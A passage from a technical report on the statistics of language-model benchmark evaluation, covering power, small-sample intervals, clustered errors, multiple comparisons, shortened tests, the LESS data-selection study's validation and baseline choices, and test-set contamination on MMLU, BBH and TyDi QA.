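| All of BBH | 6,511 | 1.6 points |
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 1.1 points |

Macro-averaging over subjects raises the MMLU figure to 1.3 points. An evaluator would need about 2,300 questions to detect a gain of 2.6 points, and about 15,700 to detect a gain of 1 point, which is more than MMLU has.

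The share of questions on which the models disagree matters as much as the number of questions. If they disagree on only 5% of questions, a set of 920 can detect a gain of 2.1 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests estimating this share on validation data. For models submitted to the second version of SQuAD, agreement on the validation set correlated at 0.99 with agreement on the test set. MMLU's 1,540 validation questions are enough for such an estimate, but BBH and TyDi QA would need a pilot run on other data.

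An underpowered test also exaggerates the gains it detects. Suppose a new method truly adds 2 points on BBH and the evaluator uses 920 questions with 20% disagreement. A measured gain is significant only if it exceeds 2.9 points. This happens 27% of the time, and the significant gains average 3.8 points (own calculations). If researchers publish only their significant results, the average published gain will be almost twice the true one.

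Card and colleagues found that underpowered comparisons were common in earlier language research. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected from papers using SQuAD and GLUE, an older set of language tests, came from comparisons with adequate power. On MRPC, a paraphrase test with 1,725 examples, a typical comparison could detect gains of 1.6 points or more, but the average reported gain was 0.6.

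When a model samples its answers, asking each question several times also increases statistical power. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. According to Wang, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, by 8 for a paired one, and by 2 to 4 for a paired one that averages many answers per problem.

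Using another model as the judge, as some evaluators do for TyDi QA, adds an error that these formulas miss. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for how verdicts change with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding more questions doesn't remove this error, because a biased judge applies the same bias to every answer.

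### One task or one language

If a model gets all 40 questions in a BBH task right, p is 1 and the usual formula gives

√(1 × 0 ÷ 40) = 0

If a model answers all 40 questions in a task correctly, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval with zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake on that task. If it gets 38 right, the interval runs from 88% to an impossible 102%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation isn't accurate enough when there are few questions or when scores are near 0 or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. The usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws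 new samples from the observed results, failed in a similar way. It can't estimate the uncertainty in a perfect score, because every new sample is perfect too.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

To calculate the Bayesian interval, we first assume that every true score from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then update those probabilities with the results. The table compares the intervals for a 40-question task (own calculations).

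| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 100 to 100 | 91.2 to 100 | 91.4 to 99.9 |
| 38 of 40 | 88.2 to 101.8 | 83.5 to 98.6 | 83.5 to 98.5 |

Both take one line of code in Python's SciPy library. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

For two models on one small task, the exact version of McNemar's test replaces the 3.84 threshold. It gives the probability that a fair coin would divide the disagreements at least as unevenly. If one model wins six disagreements and loses one, it leads by 12.5 points on a 40-question task, but a coin would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time. A model needs at least six wins, with no losses, to reach the 5% level (a lead of 15 points), since five wins and no losses give 6.25% (own calculations). Statements such as "the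 largest gain is on causal judgement" are therefore nearly worthless when each task has 40 questions.

Scores for one TyDi QA language need a different method because F1 gives partial credit instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Bowyer and colleagues' warning against using the usual formula for F1 applies to an F1 calculated once from the totals for a whole test. Token F1 is an average over questions, so the central limit theorem applies if there are enough of them. For Bengali, which has only 113 questions, a permutation test is safer. It randomly swaps the two models' scores on some of the questions, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. Even then, the Bengali score itself is uncertain by up to 9 points in either direction (own calculation for a score near 50).

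These problems matter less for an average over all tasks, because errors in individual intervals partly cancel out. But a task with a perfect score still adds no error to the macro-average formula. A practical correction is to add one right and one wrong answer to each task before calculating its error. A task with 40 of 40 correct then has an error of about 2.3 points instead of zero (own calculation). The added answers don't count toward the reported score.

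### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far assume independent questions. If five questions share a passage that a model misreads, it may get all five wrong, and they provide less information than five unrelated ones. To allow for this, the evaluator subtracts the average score from each question's score, adds up the results within each group, squares these sums, and divides the root of their total by n:

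SE(clustered) = √(Σ (sum of deviations in one group)²) ÷ n

The same formula applies to the differences between two models' scores. Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic's models on three tests. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and almost doubled it on MGSM, where the same mathematics problem appears in ten languages. On RACE-H, a reading exam with about three questions per passage, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

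The groups to look for in these benchmarks are MMLU history questions about the same extract, TyDi QA questions about the same article, and BBH questions that a program generated from one template. If an evaluator runs each question with several prompts, the answers to one question also form a group. Treating 1,000 questions with five prompts each as 5,000 questions would make the standard error far too small.

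Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how costly shared templates can be. On GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, a score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2. An old rule from survey research predicts the increase as a factor of

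√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. For these problems ρ was 0.74, so the rule gives 2.8. In new data the factor was 3.5, mainly because the 100-template samples used up much of the available stock and were more precise than the rule assumes. Allowing for the limited stock brought the prediction to 3.5 as well.

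The correction becomes unreliable with very few groups. Qiu also calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Intervals that treat TyDi QA's nine languages as a sample of all languages could be unreliable for the same reason.

BBH raises the same issue with its tasks. The standard error of 1.6 applies to a gain on these 23 tasks. For a claim about reasoning in general, the evaluator has to treat the tasks as a sample and account for gains that may differ between them. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 6 points across tasks, and the models disagree on 20% of the questions. The variation between tasks raises the standard error of the average gain from 1.5 to 1.9 points with 40 questions per task, and from 0.6 to 1.4 with all BBH questions, so the extra questions help less than they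 would if the gains were equal across tasks (own calculations). The evaluator can estimate the wider error from real results by dividing the standard deviation of the 23 task gains by √23.

### Testing many things at once

At the 5% level, one in 20 comparisons of equally good models will look significant. Testing three unrelated benchmarks gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive, and testing each of the 23 BBH tasks gives a 69% chance. Among MMLU's 57 subjects, about three will show a significant change even if the training did nothing (own calculations).

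Holm's method corrects for making several comparisons. The evaluator sorts the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the evaluator multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the last by 1, stopping at the first result above 0.05. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-values for the LESS gains are 0.004 on TyDi QA, 0.11 on BBH and below 0.001 on MMLU. After the correction, the gains on MMLU and TyDi QA are still significant and the gain on BBH still isn't. With the unpaired errors, the TyDi QA p-value would be 0.04, which the correction raises to 0.09 (own calculations).

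*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a Python library for such tests, applied the method to a published table of nine models' MMLU scores. Ranking the models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant: 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points.

Chandrahas had only the average scores, so the tests were unpaired. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, paired tests would have found all three gaps significant even after the correction (own calculation). The lack of question-level results added more uncertainty to this ranking than the number of comparisons did.

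The number of comparisons should include unreported ones, such as those with other prompts, shot counts or versions of the method. For a search through MMLU's 57 subjects, Holm's method may be too strict to detect any differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, a common alternative, limits the expected share of false findings among the results reported as significant. It suits a search for ideas to test again on new questions.

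Another option is to choose one overall measure in advance. LESS gains an average of 3.3 points across the three benchmarks, and the macro-average formula with a correlation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.7 for this gain (own calculation). The overall advantage of LESS is therefore well supported for Llama-2-7B, although its advantage on BBH is not.

### The case for and against shorter tests

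Running a full benchmark for every model, seed and prompt takes a lot of compute. On BBH with chain of thought, a model may write hundreds of tokens for each of 6,511 questions, and a study with five methods and three seeds repeats this 15 times. Researchers have looked for small sets of questions that give nearly the same result as the full benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) surveys this work, which includes choosing a fixed subset, predicting the missing scores, and adaptive testing, where earlier answers determine the next question.

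*tinyBenchmarks* (2024), the best-known method, uses the results of earlier models to choose 100 MMLU questions that represent the rest, and estimates a new model's full score with an average error of about 2 points. With 100 random questions, the average error would be almost 4 points (own calculation). *EffiEval* (2025) chooses questions that cover as many of a model's internal capabilities as possible. It reports strong correlations with full results, but acknowledges that such a subset may distort the original mix of questions.

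An average error of 2 points is good enough to place a model roughly, but not to compare two models that are 2 points apart. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used hundreds of models with known results to check how often a shortened test put two models in the same order as the full one. For each shortening method, they report the smallest difference in full scores at which the two orders match at least 80% of the time.

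With ten BBH questions, the best selection method could tell two models apart only if their scores differed by at least 6 points, and most methods needed a difference of about 15. With tinyBenchmarks, the required difference fell from 16 points at ten questions to 4 at 100 and 1 at 1,000. From about 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the elaborate methods.

Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are close. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, 51% of model pairs were too close for any method to order reliably, and 21% were still too close with 1,000 questions.

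Even these figures are optimistic for a researcher who wants to claim an improvement. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, whereas an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires 2.8. Agreement with the full benchmark also doesn't account for the random error that comes from the full benchmark's own choice of questions.

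There are other reasons to doubt that a small set of carefully selected questions can replace a large test. Madaan and colleagues tried item analysis, a technique from school examinations that removes questions that don't separate strong candidates from weak ones, and found that it did little to reduce noise. Wang argues that when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, no small set of questions can give a reliable signal. And because most methods choose questions using the results of earlier models, a new kind of training may change answers in ways that the chosen questions can't capture.

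MMLU and TyDi QA take little compute to run, so there is little reason to shorten them. BBH takes more compute, and a random sample is reasonable while a method is still in development, as long as every model answers the same questions. Forty questions per task are enough to notice a gain of 5 points or a fault in the prompt. For the final comparison, a researcher who expects a gain of 2 or 3 points should run all of BBH on the new method and the baseline, even if that means using the sample for everything else.

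## Choosing data, checkpoints and baselines with very small validation sets

Benchmarks often supply very few questions for choosing training data or deciding which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to test. In the LESS study, Xia and colleagues had nine TyDi QA examples for both purposes.

### The LESS experiment

The pool contains 270,679 training examples from four datasets: 100,000 each from FLAN V2 and CoT, 55,668 from Open Assistant and 15,011 from Dolly. LESS selects 5% of them (about 13,500) by comparing them with a few solved examples from one benchmark (the target examples).

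The method predicts what a single training step would do. A gradient describes how the loss changes as each of the model's weights changes, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If a model takes a step on training example z with learning rate η, its loss on target example t changes by roughly

−η × (gradient for t) · (gradient for z)

where the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on z should also lower the loss on t. In practice the procedure has four steps.

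1. Train the base model for four epochs (passes through the data) on a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. At each checkpoint, compute and compress the gradients for the whole pool and for the target examples.
3. Average the target gradients within each subject, task or language. Score every training example by its greatest similarity to any of these averages, and keep the top 5%.
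4. Train the base model on the selected examples for four epochs.

Xia and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, with three runs per setting. The table gives the averages. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Benchmark and model | Base model | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool | LESS − random | LESS − base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-2-7B | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | +3.7 | +4.6 |
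| MMLU, Llama-2-13B | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| BBH, Llama-2-7B | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 | +2.6 | +3.2 |
| BBH, Llama-2-13B | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 | +3.6 | +4.4 |
| BBH, Mistral-7B | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| TyDi QA, Llama-2-7B | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 | +3.5 | +9.8 |
| TyDi QA, Llama-2-13B | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
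| TyDi QA, Mistral-7B | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 | +3.4 | +10.7 |

LESS beats random selection in all nine comparisons. The paper describes the gains as 2 to 5 points across all models and datasets, but four of the nine are below 2. (For Mistral-7B on BBH, an appendix gives 56.8 instead of 56.0.)

LESS selects data for one benchmark at a time, so the three LESS scores for each base model come from three models trained on different data. No single model in the study scored 50.2 on MMLU, 41.5 on BBH and 56.2 on TyDi QA.

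The researchers also trained the two stronger models on data selected with Llama-2-7B's gradients. On TyDi QA, Llama-2-13B scored 57.5 with that data and 54.6 with data selected using its own gradients. In theory, a model's own gradients should select better data. Because the result went the other way by 2.9 points, the 1.6-point gain over random selection in the same setting is hard to interpret.

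### Three uses for the same examples

The target examples are the solved examples that come with each benchmark: 285 for MMLU, 69 for BBH and nine for TyDi QA. Xia and colleagues used them to select the training data. They then evaluated each model on them after every epoch and kept the best of the four checkpoints. They also used the same examples as demonstrations in the test prompts.

The nine TyDi QA examples cover one language each, so a single Bengali paragraph and question guide the data selection for Bengali, help decide which checkpoint to keep, and appear before all 113 Bengali test questions. If that example is unusual, it affects all three steps.

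The normal 1-shot prompt is unsuitable for scoring checkpoints on TyDi QA. The only demonstration in each language is the validation question itself, so the prompt would contain the answer. The evaluator has to leave out the demonstration or take one from another language, which means choosing the checkpoint under different conditions from the final test.

### How much nine examples can tell

If a model gets about half of nine questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 9), or 16.7 points. With five correct answers out of nine, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 27% to 81%. TyDi QA gives partial credit, so its standard error can be slightly lower, at 13.3 points if F1 scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across questions. A single answer can still move the average by 11 points (own calculations).

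Comparing checkpoints on the same questions reduces the error, but nine questions are still far too few. Suppose one checkpoint is truly 2 points better than another and the two disagree on 20% of questions. On nine questions, the better checkpoint scores higher 40% of the time, the worse one scores higher 30% of the time, and they tie otherwise. An evaluator who breaks ties at random therefore picks the better checkpoint 55% of the time. The table extends the calculation to the other benchmarks (own calculations, treating every answer as right or wrong).

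| Benchmark | Validation examples | Standard error of a score near 50 | Chance of picking the better checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 285 | 3.0 | 78% |
| BBH | 69 | 6.0 | 65% |
| TyDi QA | 9 | 16.7 | 55% |

Picking the better checkpoint 90% of the time would take about 820 questions.

Using the loss instead of the score reduces noise because the loss changes even when the answer doesn't. But Xia and colleagues found that a lower validation loss does not always come with higher accuracy, and when they describe how they chose checkpoints, they don't specify which of the two they used. Nayak and colleagues found the same mismatch in data selection. They trained Llama-2-7B on the 500 examples closest to the targets, as measured by either LESS gradients or an ordinary text-similarity model. The gradient-selected data gave a lower loss on the target examples, but the text-similarity data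 gave better test scores on four of five benchmarks.

### The authors' caveat, and how to test their reply

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that choosing checkpoints this way might introduce some bias because the validation set is so small, citing TyDi QA's nine examples. They say that in practice they haven't found the bias to affect comparisons between methods, but they give no figures.

The reply is plausible in one respect. The test questions are separate from the validation examples, so a checkpoint that scores best by luck on nine examples doesn't get an inflated test score. The choice among the four checkpoints is just almost random, which adds noise to the results for both LESS and random data selection.

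Unlike random selection, LESS picks training data for its effect on these validation examples, so they no longer measure a LESS model's performance on unseen questions. Its validation results may keep improving after its test results have stopped, and the rule may then keep a later epoch than it would for a model trained on randomly selected data. Reusing the examples as demonstrations in the test prompt may matter more, because LESS models have trained on similar data, which could help them use those particular demonstrations. Part of the gain might then disappear with different demonstrations.

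Three experiments would test the reply:

- Publish the test scores of all four checkpoints for every method. If LESS leads by a similar margin after each epoch, the checkpoint rule made no difference.
- Repeat the test with demonstrations that played no part in the selection.
- Select the data again with several other sets of nine TyDi QA questions, taken from the training file. The three runs in the study all used the same nine, so their standard deviations say nothing about how much the result depends on them.

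Most of the additional compute for the last experiment goes to the training runs. The experiment can reuse the stored gradients for the pool, and Xia and colleagues report that the selection step takes under a minute.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* partly tests this. Its researchers trained every model for two epochs and don't describe selecting a checkpoint. LESS still beat random selection by 4.8 points on TyDi QA, so that gain doesn't seem to depend on the checkpoint rule. On MMLU, which they ran without demonstrations, the gain was 0.9 points, compared with 3.7 in the original study. The data pool, training method and selection rule also differed, so the missing demonstrations may not explain the smaller gain. LESS had only one run in this comparison.

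### Better than random, or better than no training?

The LESS results show why every comparison should include the base model. On MMLU, LESS beats random selection with all three models, but training on LESS-selected data lowers Llama-2-13B's score from 55.3 to 54.0 and Mistral-7B's from 62.4 to 61.8. Random selection lowers both scores further, and training on the full pool also lowers them.

The random baseline is often weak. In four of the nine comparisons, training on a random 5% of the data left the model below its starting point (own count). Reporting only the gain over random selection would make Mistral-7B's MMLU result look like a 1.8-point improvement, even though the untuned model scored higher. The MMLU score therefore doesn't support tuning, though tuning may still be worthwhile if the base model is unsuitable as an assistant for other reasons.

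The random baseline in the opening example, at 45.0, is also slightly below the 45.6 that Xia and colleagues report for the untuned Llama-2-7B. Careful selection therefore gains 2.3 points over the untuned model, compared with 2.9 over the random baseline (own calculation).

When the starting model has already had instruction tuning, further training can do more harm. Song and colleagues put the starting model, random selection and the full dataset side by side, which makes the pattern easy to see. They trained three such models on 30% of the GSM8K training data, chosen by their own method or at random:

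| Starting model | No further training | Random 30% | Their method, 30% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 38.7 | 50.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72.1 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 64.7 |

The data selection method beats random selection by about 4 points with every model. Training on the selected data improves Mistral's score by almost 17 points over the starting model, but lowers Llama 3's by 6 points.

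Han and Huang leave out both baselines in their main benchmark results. After training on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of responses written by GPT-4, Llama-3.1-8B scores 61.8 on MMLU with all the data and 63.5 with their selected 10%. The selected examples may be better than the rest. Alternatively, training on this data may lower the score, and training on a tenth of it may lower the score less, in which case a random 10% would score about as well. The missing baselines would distinguish these explanations.

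Training on the full pool is also a useful baseline because it may take no more computation than selecting the data. LESS computes gradients for the whole pool at four checkpoints. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* estimates that a gradient pass takes as much computation as a training pass, so this step alone takes about as much as four epochs on the full pool (own calculation). Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a post by members of the LESS team, says that selection and training together take less time than training on everything. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that preparing the gradients accounts for at least 97% of the combined computation for gradients and final training in their version of LESS. This computation is easier to justify for someone who will reuse the stored gradients for many benchmarks.

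In the LESS study, training on the full pool beat training on LESS-selected data in four of the nine comparisons, all with the two Llama models on MMLU and BBH.

When Xia and colleagues trained on the target examples alone, they chose the best of ten checkpoints by evaluating them on those same examples. A model can memorise nine answers, so this is a poor way to distinguish a good checkpoint from an overtrained one. With Mistral-7B, the TyDi QA scores had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs. The baseline might do better with a separate validation set.

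### Other pools and budgets

The Princeton post claims that LESS is the only method that consistently outperforms random selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* challenges this with RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations of training and target examples and needs no gradients. The researchers selected 10,000 examples separately for each of seven benchmarks, from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. They lacked the compute to run LESS on the larger pool.

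| Pool and method | MMLU | BBH | TyDi QA | Mean of these three | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000, random | 45.8 | 41.5 | 52.7 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| 200,000, LESS | 46.7 | 41.8 | 57.5 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| 200,000, RDS+ | 47.0 | 42.7 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| 5.8 million, random | 46.9 | 42.1 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 40.7 |
| 5.8 million, RDS+ | 47.5 | 42.9 | 54.9 | 48.4 | 50.5 |

Which method scores higher depends on the benchmarks. LESS leads RDS+ by 1.3 points on the three benchmarks used in the LESS study but trails it by 2.2 on all seven. With the larger pool, RDS+ beats random selection by nearly 10 points on the seven benchmarks but by only 1 point on these three. Most of the seven-benchmark advantage comes from GSM8K and from AlpacaEval, where another model judges chat replies. The three-benchmark means and all differences were calculated for this report.

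The researchers chose RDS+ after comparing several variants in the same 200,000-example setting, which favours it somewhat over the methods they used as published. This probably has little effect on the ranking, because two of the rejected variants still averaged 45.4 and 45.8, more than LESS.

In a further experiment, the researchers selected 326,000 examples from the larger pool to train one model for all seven benchmarks. RDS+ had a higher average score than random selection, but on MMLU it scored 50.2 and random selection scored 52.2. The researchers also tried target examples from outside the test benchmarks. Targets from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, gave a TyDi QA score of 57.3, slightly above the 56.3 from benchmark targets. This suggests that nine examples from the benchmark aren't always needed. But the result depends on the pool. With a newer pool and Llama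 3.1, targets from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, gave a TyDi QA score of 49.4, while random selection gave 71.1.

Diddee and Ippolito (2025), in *Chasing Random*, tested four methods that look for generally good examples without using a target benchmark. Across more than 60 combinations of dataset, budget and evaluation, none consistently beat random selection. One method, Cherry, looked best on the Dolly dataset at a smaller budget but came last at a budget of 10,000 examples. Someone who compared methods at the smaller budget before a larger run would have picked the wrong one.

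Their results also depend on the test. Random selection did worst on MMLU alone but was competitive on the average of seven benchmarks. Their choice of training settings may have contributed to this. They kept the configuration that best reproduced the published MMLU scores of most of the selection methods, which could favour those methods on MMLU over a random baseline that had no published score to match. They did not test LESS, so their study is stronger evidence against general quality filters than against selecting data for a particular task.

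Similarly, *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) finds that random sampling is always competitive with five methods that rank examples by difficulty, and is often the best. For most methods, scores stopped rising by the time the models had been trained on half the data. When a pool has this much redundancy, most large subsets are good enough to train on.

Nayak and colleagues examine LESS most carefully, because they separate its gradients from its selection rule. The original rule keeps the examples with the highest similarity to any target, and it did consistently worse than the alternatives on three of five benchmarks. They suspect it fills the training set with examples close to only a few targets. A round-robin rule, in which each target in turn gets its closest remaining example, worked better at small budgets. With that rule, LESS gradients gave Llama-2-7B the best results on BBH, TyDi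 QA and MMLU-Pro.

The advantage generally shrank as the budget grew from 500 to 10,000 examples, and random selection often matched other popular methods on TyDi QA and MMLU-Pro. Simpler representations matched or beat LESS when the data pool was Dolci Instruct instead. In some settings, even the strongest methods did not beat the model without training. According to the paper, earlier work often omits this baseline.

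Nayak and colleagues also prove that the gain over random selection has an upper limit, which falls as the budget B grows. The limit's main term is proportional to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the gradient features. With d = 8,192, that term falls by less than 0.04% between 500 and 10,000 examples (own calculation). The theorem therefore explains the observed decline only if the features effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible.

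Zhang and colleagues tested LESSER, a version of LESS that needs less compute, on four base models, five benchmarks and three budgets. Its scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average and from those of random selection by 2.6. LESSER therefore behaved more like LESS than like random selection, but these are absolute differences, which count a loss of 2 points the same as a gain of 2, so the 2.6 points are not an average gain over random selection. Most of the baseline scores come from Nayak and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

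Overall, selecting data for a known task has better support than filtering for general quality. Several studies with different data pools and training settings have found that LESS improves results on TyDi QA. Its gains on MMLU and BBH were much smaller in the one later study that tested both.

### A procedure

The official solved examples should remain the demonstrations, because published scores depend on them. Other questions can guide the remaining choices. The table below shows one possible division. Its last column repeats the earlier calculation for two checkpoints that are 2 points apart (own calculations).

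| Benchmark | For selecting data | For choosing a checkpoint | Chance of picking the better checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 285 of the 1,540 validation questions, five per subject | The other 1,255 | 94% |
| BBH | 230 test questions, ten per task | 690 test questions, 30 per task | 88% |
| TyDi QA | 90 training questions, ten per language | 900 training questions, 100 per language | 91% |

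BBH has no spare questions, so this division removes 920 from the test and leaves 5,591. Every model in the comparison then has to be scored on those 5,591.

1. Assign the questions to their uses before training and publish the lists. Keep the TyDi QA questions set aside for checkpoints out of the training pool.
2. Fix the checkpoint rule in advance. The simplest is to keep the last epoch for every model, which needs no validation questions. If the rule is the highest validation score, state how to break ties, and publish the test scores of the other checkpoints as well.
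3. Use the same validation questions to settle the number of epochs, the learning rate and the variant of the method. Give the random baseline as many attempts at tuning as the new method.
4. Report the untuned starting model, at least three random subsets of the same size, and the full pool. Include the computation spent on selection. State whether the scores come from one model or from a separate model for each benchmark.
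5. Repeat the selection with at least three different sets of target examples, and report the spread.
6. Before training, name at least one benchmark that will play no part in any choice, including the choice of target examples. Run it once, on the final models and the baselines, and report the result whatever it is. GSM8K would suit a method developed on MMLU, BBH and TyDi QA, provided that its questions haven't influenced the development.

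## Checking whether the model has trained on the test or on its format

Keeping validation and test questions separate does not help if the test questions were already in the training data. A model can also score higher by training on examples that only resemble the test. These two cases affect a claimed improvement differently.

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data, so the model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. If this affects a share c of the questions, and the model gets a share m of them right instead of p, its score rises by c × (m − p). If a model would score 50% without contamination and remembers every leaked answer, 5.8% of MMLU, or about 810 questions, would have to leak to produce the 2.9-point gain in the opening example (own calculation).

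The instruction data may instead contain the benchmark's own training split, and TyDi QA has a large one. Training on it is legitimate and leaves the test questions unseen, but it teaches the model the expected form of the answers far better than one demonstration could. The model's score therefore isn't comparable with that of a model that hasn't trained on the split.

Task practice is training on other data of the same kind as the test, such as multiple-choice questions from a different exam. It usually raises scores on new questions in that format too, but the gain is easy to mistake for new knowledge.

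The effect of leaked test questions also depends on when they enter training. If two models share a base model, test questions in the pretraining data affect both, and much of the effect cancels out when the models are compared. Questions in the instruction data affect only the models trained on them, which is a particular risk for data selection. Suppose the LESS pool contained copies of 100 of the 1,713 TyDi QA test questions. A random 5% of the pool would include about five copies, but a method that looks for examples similar to TyDi QA might pick all 100. If the model recalled every copied answer, the 95 extra copies would add about 2.6 points, most of LESS's 3.5-point gain over random selection (own calculation).

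### How each benchmark gets into training data

MMLU's questions came from public websites, so a web crawl can pick them up without anyone copying the benchmark. Gema and colleagues traced most of the faulty formal logic questions to an Oxford University Press site, and traced most machine learning questions to exam papers, assignments and online quizzes.

*FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for preparing pretraining data, reports a scan of about 62 million documents for text from nine benchmarks. The researchers found an overlap in 243 documents and removed them before training. MMLU was the most affected, with 117 documents and 322 questions. The 243 documents are only 0.0004% of the corpus, but the 322 questions would be 2.3% of MMLU's test file if they all came from it. Perfect recall of those questions would then add about 1.1 points to a score of 50 (own calculations).

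MMLU also comes with an auxiliary training set of about 100,000 questions, taken from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. Training on it gives a model practice at the task but does not count as contamination, even if the set appears as "MMLU train" in a list of training data.

Researchers test models on TyDi QA's development file, which TensorFlow labels "validation". A developer who excludes only files labelled "test" from the training data would therefore train on the test questions.

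Something like this may have happened with xP3, a collection of about 80 million training examples in 46 languages. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained BLOOMZ and mT0 on it in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*. They held out three kinds of task for evaluation, but not question answering. BigScience's *Dataset Card for xP3* lists extractive question answering, the category TyDi QA belongs to, among the training tasks.

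*Aya Model* (2024), the report on a later multilingual model, leaves BLOOMZ and mT0 out of its comparison on TyDi QA, translation and summarisation because those models' training data include the evaluation splits. The paper gives this reason for all three tests together, so anyone who trains on xP3, the data used for both models, should check which TyDi QA files it contains. Until that is checked, a TyDi QA score for BLOOMZ or mT0 is not evidence of performance on unseen questions.

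The Aya model trained on the gold passage task but not on the validation questions. Its training data came partly from an extended xP3 and partly from the Aya Collection, which *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes as 513 million instruction pairs in 114 languages. The model's developers filtered the collection to keep evaluation data out. The full collection doesn't have this filtering, so anyone who downloads it has to look up the source datasets and their splits.

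BBH has no training split, so any BBH question in the training data is a test question, apart from the standard demonstrations. The BIG-Bench files are online and contain a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove them. This works only if developers search for the marker and every copy includes it, and someone who reformats the questions or quotes one in a blog post can easily leave the marker out. Developers can also use the templates of tasks such as web of lies to generate as many new questions as they want. Training on these gives the model practice at the task without using test questions, although a generator could reproduce a short Boolean expression from the test by chance.

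### Searching for copied text

The usual check looks for runs of words (n-grams) that a training document shares with a test question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, describes a typical version. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and an optional passage, then looks for shared runs of eight words. The overlap score gives extra weight to rare runs and requires a closer match for short test items. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. The reasoning examples for instruction tuning had the highest match rate, at 0.026% of documents.

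These low rates are only partly reassuring. They count documents, but an evaluator needs to know what share of the test questions leaked. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Developers also tend to clean their data only for the benchmarks they care about. *K2-Horizon* covers the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, and *FLUX* covers nine, including MMLU but not BBH or TyDi QA.

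A match between test and training text can have causes other than a leak. TyDi QA's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in most pretraining data, so a match on the passage alone isn't a leak. Two BBH questions from the same template can share long runs of words and still have different answers.

A clean-up can also miss exact copies of test questions. The developers of Olmo 3, whose training data is open, ran a standard search for test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

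### Searching for rephrased questions

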